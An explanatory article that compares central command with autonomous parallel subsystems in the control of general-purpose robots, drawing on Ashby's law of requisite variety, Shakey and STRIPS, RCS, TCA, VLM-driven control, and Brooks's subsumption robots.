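# Central command and autonomous subsystems in the control of general-purpose robots

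## Why a robot's situations cannot be listed in advance

A general-purpose robot is built to do many kinds of physical work in places its designers have never seen. The usual example is a household robot that clears a table, fetches a glass and loads a washing machine. Its controller turns what it senses into actions, and engineers have long disagreed about whether to put one process in charge of the whole body or divide the work among subsystems that sense and act by themselves, with little or no central direction. Much of the disagreement arises because nobody can list in advance every situation the robot will meet.

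### The control loop

A robot works in a closed loop. Sensors such as cameras, joint encoders and force gauges measure the surroundings and the robot's own body. The controller uses those measurements to choose an action, the motors carry it out, and the sensors measure what changed. *Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) stresses that this loop closes through the physical world, not inside the machine. When a robot hand grips a wet glass, the controller can order a firmer grip, but whether the glass slips also depends on its weight and the film of water, and the result appears only in the next measurement. An open-loop controller instead runs through a planned movement without using sensor measurements to correct it.

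A welding arm in a car plant operates in a much easier setting. Its builders bolt it to the floor, present each car body in the same position, fence people out, and know the order of the welds. If the part comes in three variants, they program three cases. *Physical AI* acknowledges that such automation remains effective wherever engineers can specify the task and the operating conditions in advance. A robot in a stranger's home has none of these advantages. The cupboards may be in any order, the floor may be wet, a dog may walk in, and the owner may ask for something that no earlier owner asked for. A home is an open-ended environment, meaning that its possible situations are too many and too varied to list before the robot arrives. The difference is one of degree, since a factory that makes small batches and lets parts arrive in any position is already somewhat open-ended.

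### Counting the situations in a kitchen

Suppose an engineer describes a kitchen by 20 yes-or-no features, such as whether the light is on, whether the drawer is open, whether the floor is wet, and whether a child is in the room. Each feature doubles the number of possible situations, so 20 of them give 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. If the engineer spent ten seconds on each, the work would take about four months nonstop. With 30 features, there are more than one billion situations, and the same work would take about 340 years.

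Twenty features is a modest estimate. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) lists 22 axes along which one short task, such as putting a carrot on a plate, can change. They include lighting, camera position, clutter, surface height, and the object's size and shape. They also include the object's mass and surface friction, which a camera cannot see, so two situations may look identical and still require different movements. Some axes do not apply to every task, but if all 22 took only two values each, the carrot task would have 4,194,304 versions. Gao and colleagues covered 14 axes in more than 1,600 robot trials, and their taxonomy concentrates on changes made one at a time.

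The number of possible instructions grows in the same way. If an instruction has four slots (which object, from where, to where, how fast) and each slot has ten options, there are 10,000 possible instructions. *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks* (2026) notes that for robots that learn from human demonstrations, the number of combinations grows so fast with the number of factors that demonstrating each one is usually impractical.

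The count overstates how much a robot must learn, however, because many situations call for the same action. Kitchens with blue and white worktops are separate entries in the list, but the arm can move the same way in both. Gao and colleagues separate changes that alter only the camera image from changes that require a different movement. A robot may also cope with a new combination of factors if it has met each of them before. This ability depends on its policy, the function from what the robot senses to what it does next, which today is usually a trained neural network. In *Efficient Data Collection for Robotic Manipulation via Compositional Generalization* (2024), a policy whose training data deliberately varied factors such as object type and table texture succeeded in 77.5% of trials in new environments with unseen combinations of those factors. Policies trained without attention to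 such variation succeeded in 2.5%. The gap reflects the general value of varied data as well as the ability to recombine factors, but it shows that a robot need not train on every situation in the list.

Recombining familiar factors can fail when the factors depend on one another. "Put it away" means the refrigerator for milk and the cupboard for plates, and a robot that has seen all four separately may still not know which belongs with which. *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks* makes the general point that training on every value of each factor is not enough if it misses the dependencies that determine the right action.

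### Ashby's law of requisite variety

The number that matters, then, is the number of disturbances that need different responses. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby worked out what follows from that number in a founding text of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, presents regulation as a game between a source of disturbances, D, and a regulator, R. D picks a row of a table, R sees the row and picks a column, and the cell where they meet is the outcome. His first table has three of each:

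| Disturbance | Response α | Response β | Response γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

R can always produce outcome a by responding to disturbance 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ. If R had only response α, the three disturbances would produce three different outcomes and R could not control the outcome.

The law requires that no column contain the same outcome twice, as in this table, so that different disturbances lead to different outcomes when the response is the same. With r disturbances as rows and c responses as columns, each outcome then appears in at most c rows, so covering all r rows takes at least r/c different outcomes.

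Take a robot that faces 1,000 disturbances with 10 responses. Each outcome can cover at most 10 disturbances, so at least 1,000/10 = 100 different outcomes will occur, however cleverly the robot picks its responses. If only one outcome is acceptable, the robot can reach it in at most 10 cases out of the 1,000. To reach it every time the robot would need 1,000 responses, and even these would have to be the right ones, because the law sets a minimum and promises nothing beyond it. Ashby also writes the law in logarithms, with V for variety and O for outcome:

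V(O) ≥ V(D) − V(R)

In bits, the example is 9.97 − 3.32 ≈ 6.64, which is the base-2 logarithm of 100. He sums up the result as "only variety in R can force down the variety due to D".

In the real world, the condition is often less strict. In one of Ashby's examples, a tortoise's shell makes all sorts of bites and blows harmless without any response from the tortoise, whereas a fencer without armour has to meet each thrust with its own parry. A soft gripper gives a robot some of the same help, since it closes on a mug or a tumbler in the same way and holds either. When each outcome occurs k times in a column, the minimum falls to r/(kc). With k = 5 the robot above might keep its outcomes down to 20, and with k = 100 a single outcome becomes possible. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, a short restatement of the result, calls this help buffering.

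The law is a theorem about tables, so faster chips and better sensors cannot overturn it, and it contains no information about any particular kitchen. To apply it to a kitchen, someone has to find out how many disturbances there are, how many of them the furniture, the gripper and the floor absorb, and which outcomes the owner will accept.

A robot does not need a separate rule for every disturbance. Ashby discusses a water bath that a thermostat keeps between 36 and 37 °C. If someone puts a cold flask into the water, the thermostat receives no information about it until the temperature begins to change. Suppose that the heater's power rises by 200 watts for each degree that the water falls below 36.5 °C. A draught that steadily removes 40 watts then leaves the water 0.2 degrees below 36.5 °C, one that removes 73 watts leaves it 0.365 degrees below, and the water stays within the band for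 any loss up to 100 watts. This one rule handles a continuous range of disturbances that nobody listed. Ashby's law of requisite variety still holds, because the law concerns the number of different responses, and the rule lets the heater's power vary continuously too.

A regulator that corrects errors, such as a thermostat, is simple but cannot avoid small ones. Ashby shows that if it held the temperature perfectly constant, it would lose its only information about the disturbances. It also needs a quantity to measure and a known direction of correction. A robot has both when it keeps its balance, grips an object firmly enough or stays clear of a wall, but not when it is told to "tidy the kitchen". An engineer who instead tries to describe the kitchen in written facts runs into the frame problem, the difficulty of stating everything that an action leaves unchanged.

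Ashby's law of requisite variety supports neither side in the dispute over central command. Ten subsystems with two actions each have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 joint responses, enough by count for 1,000 disturbances. A single controller that can issue 1,024 different whole-body commands has the same variety. Ashby's regulator can consist of many interrelated parts, and his theorem holds however the designer arranges them. But it limits the links between them, since a regulator can achieve no more than its capacity to carry information allows. A central process that sends few distinct signals therefore cannot supply the detailed responses by itself, and the parts that receive the signals have to supply the remaining detail.

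### Where, how specific, and written or learned

Arguments about robot control often confuse three questions. The first is whether the robot makes its decisions in one process or several. The second is how specific the commands are. A leg might receive an angle for every joint many times a second, an instruction to walk forward, or only a signal to hurry. Ashby describes an arrangement near the vague end of this scale, in which a controller sets only the target and a regulator deals with all the disturbances on the way to it. The third is whether an engineer wrote the controller's rules or training produced them from examples or trial and error.

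Some of the confusion is historical. *Physical AI* credits the roboticist Rodney Brooks, whose subsumption architecture stacks parallel layers of behaviour, with challenging the idea that autonomous behaviour must depend on a centralised symbolic description of the world. That idea combines two claims that a designer could accept or reject separately. One is that control must be located in one place. The other is that the controller must represent what it knows in symbols, which in practice meant facts and rules that people wrote.

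Learned systems have made the distinction more pressing and introduced new terms. A vision-language model (VLM) takes in images and text and produces text, and it often serves as a robot's planner. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a VLM trained further to output robot movements from camera images and a verbal instruction, which makes it a policy. Some VLAs now clean homes that were not in their training data, according to Kadam and Parsa (2026) in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, although others with near-perfect benchmark scores fail after small changes to the scene. A whole-body controller, which engineers may write or train, is the fast controller that keeps a robot balanced while its legs, waist and arms carry out commanded movements.

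Robot systems combine these components in ways that do not fit the old groupings. In Mobility VLA, one of the systems that Kadam and Parsa survey, a VLM finds the destination in a video tour of the building, and a controller that needs no training drives the robot there along a map of connected places. NaVILA also divides the work, but both parts are learned, with a model giving commands in words to a policy that moves the legs. π0.5 is a single network, but it still produces a short text naming the next subtask before it produces the movement.

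The five positions in the dispute fall on the three scales roughly as follows.

| Position | Where decisions are made | How specific the commands are | Written or learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central command | In one process, for the whole robot | Very specific: each part receives its orders | Either; a written planner or a VLM |
| Autonomous parallel subsystems | In each subsystem | Few or no commands from above | Either; the classic designs are written |
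| Non-specific commands to autonomous parts | Mode or goal at the centre, movements in the parts | Vague: a mode, a goal or an intensity | Either |
| Layers at different speeds | Goals in slow layers, movements in fast ones | In between: a named subtask, a path or a code that the lower layer interprets | Either, often mixed |
| One learned policy | In one network | Very specific: the output is the movement itself | Learned |

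Central command and the single learned policy are similar in the first two columns, although their supporters often regard each other as opponents. The two approaches differ mainly in how the controller gets its knowledge and in whether it contains a separate plan that an engineer can inspect.

The scales also affect how to interpret an experiment. If a learned, undivided controller beats a written, divided one, either the learning or the lack of division could be the cause. Kadam and Parsa find this problem throughout research on VLAs, where a new architecture usually comes with new data, a different underlying model and a different training schedule. A fair test of whether to divide control would change only the division.

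## The case for central command

A household robot usually has several jobs to do with one body. If the owner asks for a glass of water while the robot is carrying plates, the robot has to decide which job comes first, and its wheels, arms and cameras all have to act on the same decision. Supporters of central command conclude that one process should store the goal, maintain the model of the world and issue commands, while the other parts supply measurements and carry out the commands.

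### Shakey and the sense-plan-act loop

The Stanford Research Institute (SRI) developed Shakey between 1966 and 1972. The Computer History Museum's *Shakey* describes it as the first mobile robot to reason about its actions. Shakey had two motor-driven wheels, a television camera, a range-finder, touch sensors like a cat's whiskers, and a radio link to a large computer that did the reasoning. In a loop known as sense-plan-act, it updated a model of the world from its sensors, used the model to work out a plan, and then carried out the plan.

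*Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984), a collection of the project's reports, describes the second, more capable version of Shakey. Its world model was a single set of logical statements about doors, walls, rooms, objects and the robot itself. One statement might place a box in a certain room, another might give the box's coordinates in feet, and a third might record that a door was open. The first version had to maintain two separate models, a grid map and a set of statements.

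Four levels of software ran above the vehicle's hardware. The lowest contained simple commands such as ROLL and TILT. The next combined these into routines such as PUSH and GO TO, which could correct some of their own errors. A planner named STRIPS chose a sequence of routines, and an executive program named PLANEX started and monitored each one. All of them relied on the same model, so the software had to keep that model consistent with the robot's movements. If a program requested the robot's position during a roll, for instance, it received an answer only after the roll had ended.

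### How STRIPS finds a plan

*STRIPS* (Fikes and Nilsson, 1971) treats planning as a search through possible states of the world. It represents each state as a list of facts in formal logic. It describes each action by its preconditions (the facts that must hold before the robot can perform it), a delete list of facts that may no longer hold afterwards, and an add list of facts that become true. STRIPS avoids the frame problem by assuming that everything else stays the same.

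Nilsson and Fikes (1970) work through a small example in *STRIPS*, a technical note they wrote before finishing the program. The robot is at place a, object B is at b and object C is at c. The goal is to have B at k and C anywhere except c. The robot can go from one place to another or push an object from one place to another, and three steps are enough to reach the goal.

| Step | Preconditions | Deleted | Added | State afterwards |
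|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | Robot at a, B at b, C at c |
| Go from a to c | Robot at a | Robot at a | Robot at c | Robot at c, B at b, C at c |
| Push C from c to b | Robot at c, C at c | Robot at c, C at c | Robot at b, C at b | Robot at b, B at b, C at b |
| Push B from b to k | Robot at b, B at b | Robot at b, B at b | Robot at k, B at k | Robot at k, B at k, C at b |

STRIPS finds this plan by working on the differences between the current state and the goal. It first tries to prove the goal from the starting facts and fails. Only pushing changes where objects are, so it selects pushing C away from c as a possible step. The robot must be at c to do this, so STRIPS makes that a subgoal, which going from a to c achieves. STRIPS leaves C's destination open until it plans the push of B. The robot must be at b to push B, so STRIPS sets C's destination to b, which saves a separate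 trip.

Working backwards from the goal keeps the search small. In a later test, Fikes and Nilsson gave STRIPS seven kinds of action and a map of four rooms along a corridor. Seven kinds of action can form 7⁶ = 117,649 sequences of six steps, even before counting the choice of box or door for each step. STRIPS found a six-step plan for switching on a light with a search tree of only 21 nodes. In the plan, the robot needlessly climbed onto a box and off again, then pushed the box to the switch, climbed onto it and turned on the light. Shakey could not climb boxes, so it never carried out the plan.

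Fikes and Nilsson argue that any repertoire of prewritten procedures is finite, and that a robot can do tasks just outside it only by chaining known actions together. They were answering researchers who asked why engineers should not write every procedure a robot would need. Their argument is a serious one for an open-ended environment, because a planner can produce sequences that nobody wrote down. But somebody still has to describe the actions and the relevant facts, and Fikes and Nilsson concede that the search becomes too large when a problem lies far beyond the robot's known abilities.

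### A chain of command in a machine shop

A step such as "push the box to the switch" is far too coarse for a motor, which may need a new command every few milliseconds. The Real-time Control System (RCS), a design from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that goes back to the mid-1970s, fills the gap with a chain of command. Albus (1994), in *A Reference Model Architecture for Intelligent Systems Design*, gives these levels for a factory:

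| Level | How far ahead it plans | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Shop | Days | Batches of orders for groups of workstations |
| Cell | Several hours | Jobs for each workstation |
| Workstation | Several minutes | Tasks for each machine |
| Equipment | About a minute | Simple moves, such as approach, grasp or insert |
| Elemental move | A few seconds | Points along a path that avoids collisions |
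| Primitive | 300 milliseconds | A smooth movement with suitable acceleration |
| Servo | 30 milliseconds | Torque or power for each motor, every 3 milliseconds |

At each level, a module divides the incoming command among its subordinates. For each subordinate, a planner works out a sequence of about ten steps, and an executor issues them one at a time while comparing the sensor readings with the plan. The level below expands only the first one or two steps, in about ten times finer detail. Five minutes of work at a workstation therefore produces about 100,000 commands to each motor, although no planner handles more than about ten steps at once. Adding detail at every level is one way to work within the limit that Ashby's law places on a centre that sends few distinct signals.

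The commands follow a standard form, the task frame. The superior specifies what to do, to which object and how fast. The subordinate's library supplies the tools needed, the conditions for starting and for breaking off, a procedure for the task, and an emergency procedure for each condition that would interrupt it. A module accepts only commands whose names appear in its library. It also has its own part of the world model, which gives the executor the current state and lets the planner predict what a proposed action would do.

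RCS distributes its computing across levels that all plan at the same time, but it counts as central command because goals come only from above. Albus writes that the first version of RCS resembled Brooks's subsumption architecture in many respects, except that RCS chose a behaviour beforehand, through a command that stated a goal, whereas subsumption chooses afterwards. Engineers built only six of the eight levels in the early-1980s version, and Albus warns against assuming that anyone has solved all the problems the design makes room for.

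### Why Simmons and Mitchell wanted a centre

In *A Task Control Architecture for Autonomous Robots*, Simmons and Mitchell explain more directly why they chose central control. They designed the Task Control Architecture (TCA) at Carnegie Mellon University for a six-legged Mars rover and for the Hero 2000, a small wheeled robot with an arm. In TCA, separate programs handle perception, planning and movement, but they send all their messages through a central controller, which decides which program should handle each message and when. Some messages request information, and others set a goal or order an action. For every goal, the controller keeps a tree of the subgoals, orders and checks that result from it.

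Their scenario for the Hero shows what they hoped to gain. The robot has collected one cup from the laboratory floor and is on its way to a second when someone asks for a printout. The printout has higher priority, so the robot leaves the second cup for later, drives to the printer and collects the paper. Its battery runs low on the way to the door. It has enough charge to make the delivery, but the door is closed, so it puts the paper down near the printer and goes to recharge.

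The tree makes such a change of goal simple. The centre can suspend the whole branch for the cup, including its subgoals and pending orders, so no part of the robot keeps working towards the old goal. In a controller without a centre, a signal of the change would have to reach each part before that part stopped.

The centre can also settle conflicts over the use of the robot's body. A vision program can reserve the motors while it takes a picture, and the centre then holds back any order that would move the robot. Without a centre, each pair of programs that might clash, such as vision and driving, would need its own arrangement, and ten programs make 45 possible pairs. The centre also has information about all the robot's goals at once, which Simmons and Mitchell consider necessary for choosing well between them.

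The same tree lets people find out what the robot is about to do and why, so they can stop a plan before the robot carries it out. For example, they might see that the robot is driving to the door to reach a workstation, and that it has to reach the workstation because someone asked for a printout. Simmons and Mitchell require the robot to be able to explain its decisions, and they want people to be able to add goals and alter plans.

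These arguments rest on the design of TCA, which Simmons and Mitchell do not test against a decentralised robot. The team had also not yet built everything in the scenario. The Hero could already collect cups, fetch printouts and avoid obstacles, but the centre still handled messages mostly in order of arrival, and the mechanisms for setting priorities and dealing with failures were unwritten. Simmons and Mitchell also accept that the centre might become a bottleneck. Each message took about 50 milliseconds, so the centre could handle roughly 20 a second. That was enough for their robots, because one message could carry a whole goal, but it would be too slow for RCS's motor commands, which were sent at more than 300 a second for each motor.

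### A vision-language model in command

With STRIPS, people have to write the facts and actions in logic. A VLM can take a camera image and an instruction in ordinary language, and engineers now command robots with general-purpose VLMs that were not built for those robots. In some systems, an engineer supplies functions, such as one that finds an object in an image and one that moves the gripper to it, and the model writes a short program that calls them. The program can contain loops and conditions, so the robot can respond to some sensor readings without querying the model again. In other systems, the model chooses the movements directly, a few at a time.

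Guo, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Transferring the Intelligence of VLMs to Robotic Control*, take the direct approach with an interface named RoboDawn. It offers the model a short list of commands, most of which apply to either the left or the right arm:

| Command | Effect |
|---|---|
| Move | Shifts the gripper along one of three axes by up to 20 cm, without turning it |
| Rotate | Turns the gripper about one of three axes by up to 90°, without shifting it |
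| Point | Sets a standard orientation, such as straight down or forward |
| Gripper | Opens or closes the fingers, or sets the gap between them |
| Home | Returns the arm to its starting position |
| Wait | Gives the scene time to settle |
| Done | Requests a check on whether the task is complete |

Distances and angles refer to the midpoint between the gripper's two fingertips, where the robot touches objects. To carry a cup 50 cm to one side, the model needs at least three move commands, and it never deals with elbow or wrist angles. Separate software plans a complete movement for each command and runs it until the robot stops. Because this software controls the joints, Guo and colleagues could use the interface on two different makes of real arm, as well as in simulation.

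Each round begins with images from several cameras, with a grid drawn over them to help the model judge positions. The model also receives the gripper's measured position, the results of its previous commands and a memory of earlier rounds. The prompt always includes a description of the robot and its workspace. The model returns a few commands (3.4 on average in the timing test), an estimate of progress, its current plan and brief notes. The robot moves, and the next round starts with new images.

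Guo and colleagues teach the model through its prompt rather than by training it on the robot. The prompt contains a primer on what each command does and, if available, recorded demonstrations of the task. They convert each recording into RoboDawn's own commands and add the measured effect of each step and a short rationale, which a VLM writes afterwards. In simulation, a single demonstration raised the best model's success rate from 53.2% to 73.6%. Leaving the model unchanged may also preserve the abilities it needs for central command. Guo and colleagues cite evidence that training a VLM to output robot movements can weaken its ability to reason and follow instructions.

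RoboDawn's written plan lets people follow what the robot is doing, but it is a less reliable guide than a STRIPS plan. Shakey carried out its STRIPS plan directly. The robot in RoboDawn carries out only the commands, so the written plan describes its next movements only to the extent that the commands match the plan.

### Out-of-date models and sensing errors

A central planner's description of the world is, at best, correct as of the last sensor reading. STRIPS took 66 to 123 seconds to plan each of Fikes and Nilsson's three test tasks. In *Shakey the robot*, the roboticist Moravec (1998) recalls that "on a very good day" Shakey could form and carry out a plan over a period of hours. Modern computers would run the same search far faster, but VLMs have brought the delay back. In the timing test, RoboDawn spent 9.74 seconds computing, including network delays, for every 2.09 seconds of movement.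 A person walking at one metre per second could cover nearly 12 metres between one set of images and the next. Blocks and baskets stay where they are during that time, but people and animals may move.

Errors in sensing do more damage when every program relies on the same model. Suppose that Shakey's estimate of its heading is wrong by two degrees. After rolling five metres, it is about 17 cm from where the model places it. If it then locates a box with its camera, the box goes into the model in the wrong place, and every later route or push that involves the box is planned from that wrong position. The SRI team made such errors less likely by making the rooms simpler than a family kitchen. They painted the blocks plain red, grey or white, chose floor tiles without visible markings and used lighting that almost eliminated shadows.

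Supporters reply that a central planner can update its model and plans while the robot acts. Shakey's model stored an estimate of the error in the robot's position and heading. RCS compares its model's predictions with sensor measurements and corrects the model. It can also replan at intervals of about a tenth of the time each plan covers, or every 30 seconds for a five-minute plan and every 3 milliseconds at the servo level. In an emergency, the executor starts a prepared recovery routine within one control cycle while the planner works on a new plan.

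TCA attaches monitors to a plan. Some check a condition once, such as whether a movement reached its target, while others check continuously for conditions such as a low battery. If an obstacle blocks the Hero's path, the robot first replans that segment, and if it finds no detour it replans larger parts of the route. RoboDawn gets a similar effect by looking again after every few commands. With one demonstration, its success rate on a set of simulated tasks rose from 31.2% to 47.2% when Guo and colleagues raised the limit from 60 commands to 240. They attribute the gain to RoboDawn's ability to recover from failures, although a higher limit also helps with tasks that need many commands even when nothing fails.

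Replanning shortens the time the robot spends acting on old information. Monitoring has a more basic limit in an open-ended environment, because TCA's monitors detect only the conditions that someone has specified, and RCS has emergency procedures only for the conditions in its task frames. Engineers could not list every situation that might arise in a kitchen, and monitoring requires them to list everything that might go wrong there. A VLM helps because it can check the whole image for problems that nobody specified, but it can also misjudge what it sees. In one of RoboDawn's failures, the model stopped pouring before the cup held enough liquid. In another, the commands were reasonable but the arm hit nearby objects while carrying them out.

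Replanning cannot make a slow central controller react in time to a collision. Simmons and Mitchell say that TCA does not suit robots that need very fast reflexes, and they put the Hero's emergency stop outside the central controller. If the robot's sensors detect an actual or impending collision, a separate routine halts it and then notifies the central controller, which plans the recovery. Shakey had a similar reflex that kept it from moving while one of its whiskers was touching something, unless the higher-level software switched the reflex off. In both robots, the reflex handled the immediate response and the central controller decided what to do next.

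## The case for autonomous parallel subsystems

At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Rodney Brooks built whole robots out of reflexes like the Hero's emergency stop. In *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot*, Brooks (1986) argues that a mobile robot needs no central control module and that its behaviour can come from many simple parts running in parallel.

### Dividing the robot by behaviour

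Sense-plan-act divides the controller by function, so the robot cannot run until an engineer has built some version of every stage from perception to motor control. Brooks instead divides the controller by behaviour. Each layer connects sensors to motors and adds a behaviour that an observer can see.

He lists eight levels of competence, starting with avoiding contact, wandering, heading for distant places and building a map, and ending with carrying out plans and reasoning about how objects behave. The engineer builds the avoidance layer first and debugs it thoroughly, then adds the next layer on top and never alters the first again. In 1986 the first two levels worked and the third was partly complete, so the levels that involve reasoning about objects were still a proposal.

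In 1986 Brooks still expected a robot to build maps and model its surroundings in three dimensions. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Brooks (1990) reports that once a robot's knowledge comes from its own sensors, the need for traditional symbolic representations soon disappears. He argues that "the world is its own best model" because it is always up to date and contains every detail, and that the robot only has to sense the right things often enough. His best-known statement of this view is the 1991 essay *Intelligence without Representation*.

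### How subsumption works

Brooks calls his design the subsumption architecture. Each layer is a network of small finite state machines, each of which is always in one of a few named states and changes state when a message arrives or a timer runs out. No machine in the 1986 robot needed more than eight states. The machines share no memory and send one another short messages along fixed wires. They do not confirm that messages arrived, and a new message overwrites any that the receiver has not yet read, so messages often get lost.

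A higher layer can interfere with a lower one in two ways. In suppression, it briefly replaces the messages entering a machine in the lower layer with its own. In inhibition, it briefly blocks the output of a machine in the lower layer without replacing it. The lower layer keeps running in both cases.

In most of the later robots, each machine's clock ticked every 0.04 seconds and one message held control of a wire for two ticks, or 0.08 seconds, so a higher layer had to keep sending messages to stay in control. If it failed and stopped sending them, messages from the lower layer got through again in less than a tenth of a second. The 1986 version used longer fixed periods, so the lower layer's messages took longer to get through again.

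### Allen crosses a room

Allen, the first robot Brooks built this way, stood about 75 cm tall and had a ring of 12 sonar sensors. Most of its computing ran on a separate machine, which exchanged signals with the robot by radio.

| Layer | What it uses | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid | Sonar echoes | Moves away from nearby objects and halts if something is directly ahead |
| Wander | A timer and the avoidance layer's measurements | Picks a new random heading about every ten seconds and bends it around obstacles |
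| Head for distant places | Sonar scans and wheel movements | Picks a far-off point and steers towards it |

Suppose Allen has stood still for a few seconds. The exploring layer blocks wandering, scans the room and picks the most distant point it can find, a doorway. It sends a heading for the doorway and Allen sets off, but then a person walks into its path.

Allen treats every sonar echo as a push away from whatever caused it, and the push weakens with the square of the distance. If an echo from one metre produces a push of 1, an echo from two metres produces 0.25 and one from half a metre produces 4. The far wall therefore has little effect, while the approaching person soon outweighs everything else. The avoidance layer adds the pushes together as vectors. A steering module in the wandering layer combines this sum with the heading for the doorway and sends the result to the wheels. This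 command suppresses the avoidance layer's own, which would only have moved Allen away from the obstacles, and the robot swerves around the person.

If the person steps directly in front of Allen, a collision detector sends a halt signal to the module that drives the robot forward. The detector has no information about the doorway or even about whether Allen is moving. It can stop the robot even in the middle of a movement, when the module that turns the wheels ignores new headings. Allen may not have followed the exploring layer's heading, so that layer adds up the movements the wheels actually made and sends a heading corrected for the robot's current position.

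Brooks reports that Allen took such detours around people and still reached its goals, even when it had to squeeze between obstacles. It hit nothing during several hours of running, although he adds that the moving obstacles were deliberately slow. With only the avoidance layer switched on, two people could herd it through doorways.

### A walking robot and a can collector

The robot Genghis weighed one kilogram and had six legs, each with one motor to swing it and another to lift it. *A Robot That Walks; Emergent Behaviors from a Carefully Evolved Network* (Brooks, 1989) reports that completely decentralised networks let it walk over rough ground and follow a person by body heat. The largest network had 57 state machines, many of them repeated for each leg, and ran on four small processors. The project took twelve weeks from first idea to finished robot.

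The lowest layers made Genghis stand up and then walk without any sensing. Further layers used force measurements to adapt its steps to uneven ground and lift its legs over obstacles, and whiskers let it raise its feet earlier. The top layers made it walk only when its infrared sensors detected a person, and turned it towards that person by changing the swing of some legs. No part of the network stored the position of the body, or even of one whole leg. Brooks believes Genghis coped with rough ground because its control was so widely distributed. He does not compare it with a centrally controlled robot with the same legs, so its success shows that this task did not require central control, but central control might still have done better.

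Herbert, a robot that collected empty drink cans from office desks, separated the parts further, as its behaviours sent one another no messages. After the wheels had lined Herbert up with a can, the arm began to move when wheel sensors showed that the body had stopped. The hand closed when something broke an infrared beam between its fingers, and the arm then pulled back. Herbert could therefore take a can from a person's hand, although nobody had programmed it to do so. A robot following a plan to pick up the can from the desk would have had to revise that plan.

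### Adding behaviours together

When two layers of a subsumption controller send commands to the same machine, one command replaces the other. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, developed a different method in the late 1980s. His behaviours, called motor schemas, each continuously produce a vector with a direction and a strength. The robot adds the vectors and moves along the sum, so every active behaviour influences every movement. The steering module of Allen, a subsumption robot, also added headings and repulsions within a layer.

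Suppose a goal far to the east pulls a robot with a strength of 1. Each chair within 2.5 metres pushes the robot away with a strength of 2.5 minus the chair's distance in metres. A chair 1.79 metres to the north-east pushes with a strength of 0.71, which is 0.5 west and 0.5 south.

| Vector | East | North |
|---|---|---|
| Pull of the goal | 1.0 | 0 |
| Push from the north-east chair | −0.5 | −0.5 |
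| **Sum with one chair** | **0.5** | **−0.5** |
| Push from a matching south-east chair | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Sum with both chairs** | **0** | **0** |

With one chair, the robot turns south-east and goes around it. With both chairs, the vectors sum to zero and the robot stops. It could easily drive between the chairs, which are about 2.5 metres apart, but if something nudges it slightly in any direction, the vectors push it back to the same spot.

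Arkin's remedy was another schema that adds a random vector and holds it for a while. In this example, an eastward push slightly stronger than 0.1 would carry the robot through the gap. Random pushes work less well in a deep dead end, where the robot must move away from its goal for a long time before it can get closer.

Allen could get stuck in the same way. When a sonar error led it to choose a goal behind a wall, the pull of the goal and the push of the wall nearly cancelled, and the net movement was too small for the steering module to send a heading. The exploring layer's idle timer then started a new scan, which freed Allen if the scan found a different goal.

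### Speed and failure

Separate paths from sensors to motors can react quickly. A single wire in Genghis could have carried more than 240 messages in the time RoboDawn took to compute its next few commands. The two machines do very different work, but the advantage of Brooks's design is that quick reactions never wait for slow work. In Allen, the avoidance layer could keep moving the robot away from people while the exploring layer processed a scan.

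The design also limits the damage when a part fails. If Shakey's planner stopped, the robot had no new plan to carry out. If Allen's exploring layer stopped, Allen would go back to wandering, and if the wandering layer stopped too, it would still move out of people's way. Brooks points out that a higher layer can override a lower one only by sending replacement messages, so if the higher layer produces nothing in time, the lower one still acts. This is a strong argument for the design in an open-ended environment, because the robot still has some sensible behaviour when the higher layers can't handle an unforeseen situation.

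This protection does not cover a layer that fails by sending bad messages. If a faulty exploring layer kept sending commands to turn left, it would control Allen's steering indefinitely, and only the obstacle reflexes would limit the harm. Allen also had single points of failure, since all its layers used the same two motor modules and depended on one radio link. Herbert, with 24 small processors on board, came closer to the ideal, but all its behaviours still sent motor commands through one shared network.

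### Layers that depend on one another

After experimenting with subsumption, Ralph Hartley and Frank Pipitone reported in 1991 that its layers were less independent than the design suggests. Because upper layers access the internal workings of lower ones, an engineer cannot design or change one layer independently of the others.

Allen's wiring makes it difficult to change one layer without affecting the others. The steering module in the wandering layer reads the sum of the sonar pushes from inside the avoidance layer and compares the combined force with a threshold. If an engineer fits new sonars that make every push twice as strong, the steering module will bend headings more sharply and the robot will get stuck in different places. This will also change the behaviour of the exploring layer, which sends its headings through the same module.

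Brooks's answer is the rule that engineers never alter a working layer. Genghis gained every new ability through additions alone, and Brooks writes that he had little trouble finding faults because anyone could see what the robot was doing wrong. But the rule protects the upper layers only while the body stays the same. A household robot that gets a new gripper may need changes to its lowest layers. Brooks also lists as an unsolved problem how to make more than about a dozen behaviours work together productively. Some designers have since replaced the wires between behaviours with a central selector, which needs far fewer connections.

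### Tasks that go beyond the senses

David Kirsh, a cognitive scientist, makes a broader objection in *Today the Earwig, Tomorrow Man?*, also from 1991. He accepts that a creature can do a lot by reacting to what it senses, but argues that many ordinary tasks require concepts. Concepts let an agent recognise the same thing under different appearances and reason about it when it is out of sight. His examples include predicting what other people will do, taking precautions against a future danger, following a new recipe, and rearranging a refrigerator to make room for a pot.

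The objection applies directly to a household robot. When the owner asks for milk, the carton is behind a closed refrigerator door, where the robot's sensors cannot detect it. Something inside the robot therefore has to connect milk with the refrigerator, even if the world is its own best model.

Brooks replies that it is unfair to reject an approach because of tasks it has not yet tackled, just as nobody complains that a medical expert system cannot climb mountains. He also admits that his side, like its opponents, can only hope that its successes will generalise. Toto, a later robot, is a more concrete answer. It followed walls and corridors using 12 sonars and a compass, and whenever it found a new landmark, an unused behaviour in its network came to represent that place. Links connected the behaviours of neighbouring places. When someone pressed a button to choose a destination, activation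 spread from that destination's behaviour through these links. At each landmark, the activation directed the robot towards the next one, without any part of Toto storing the whole route.

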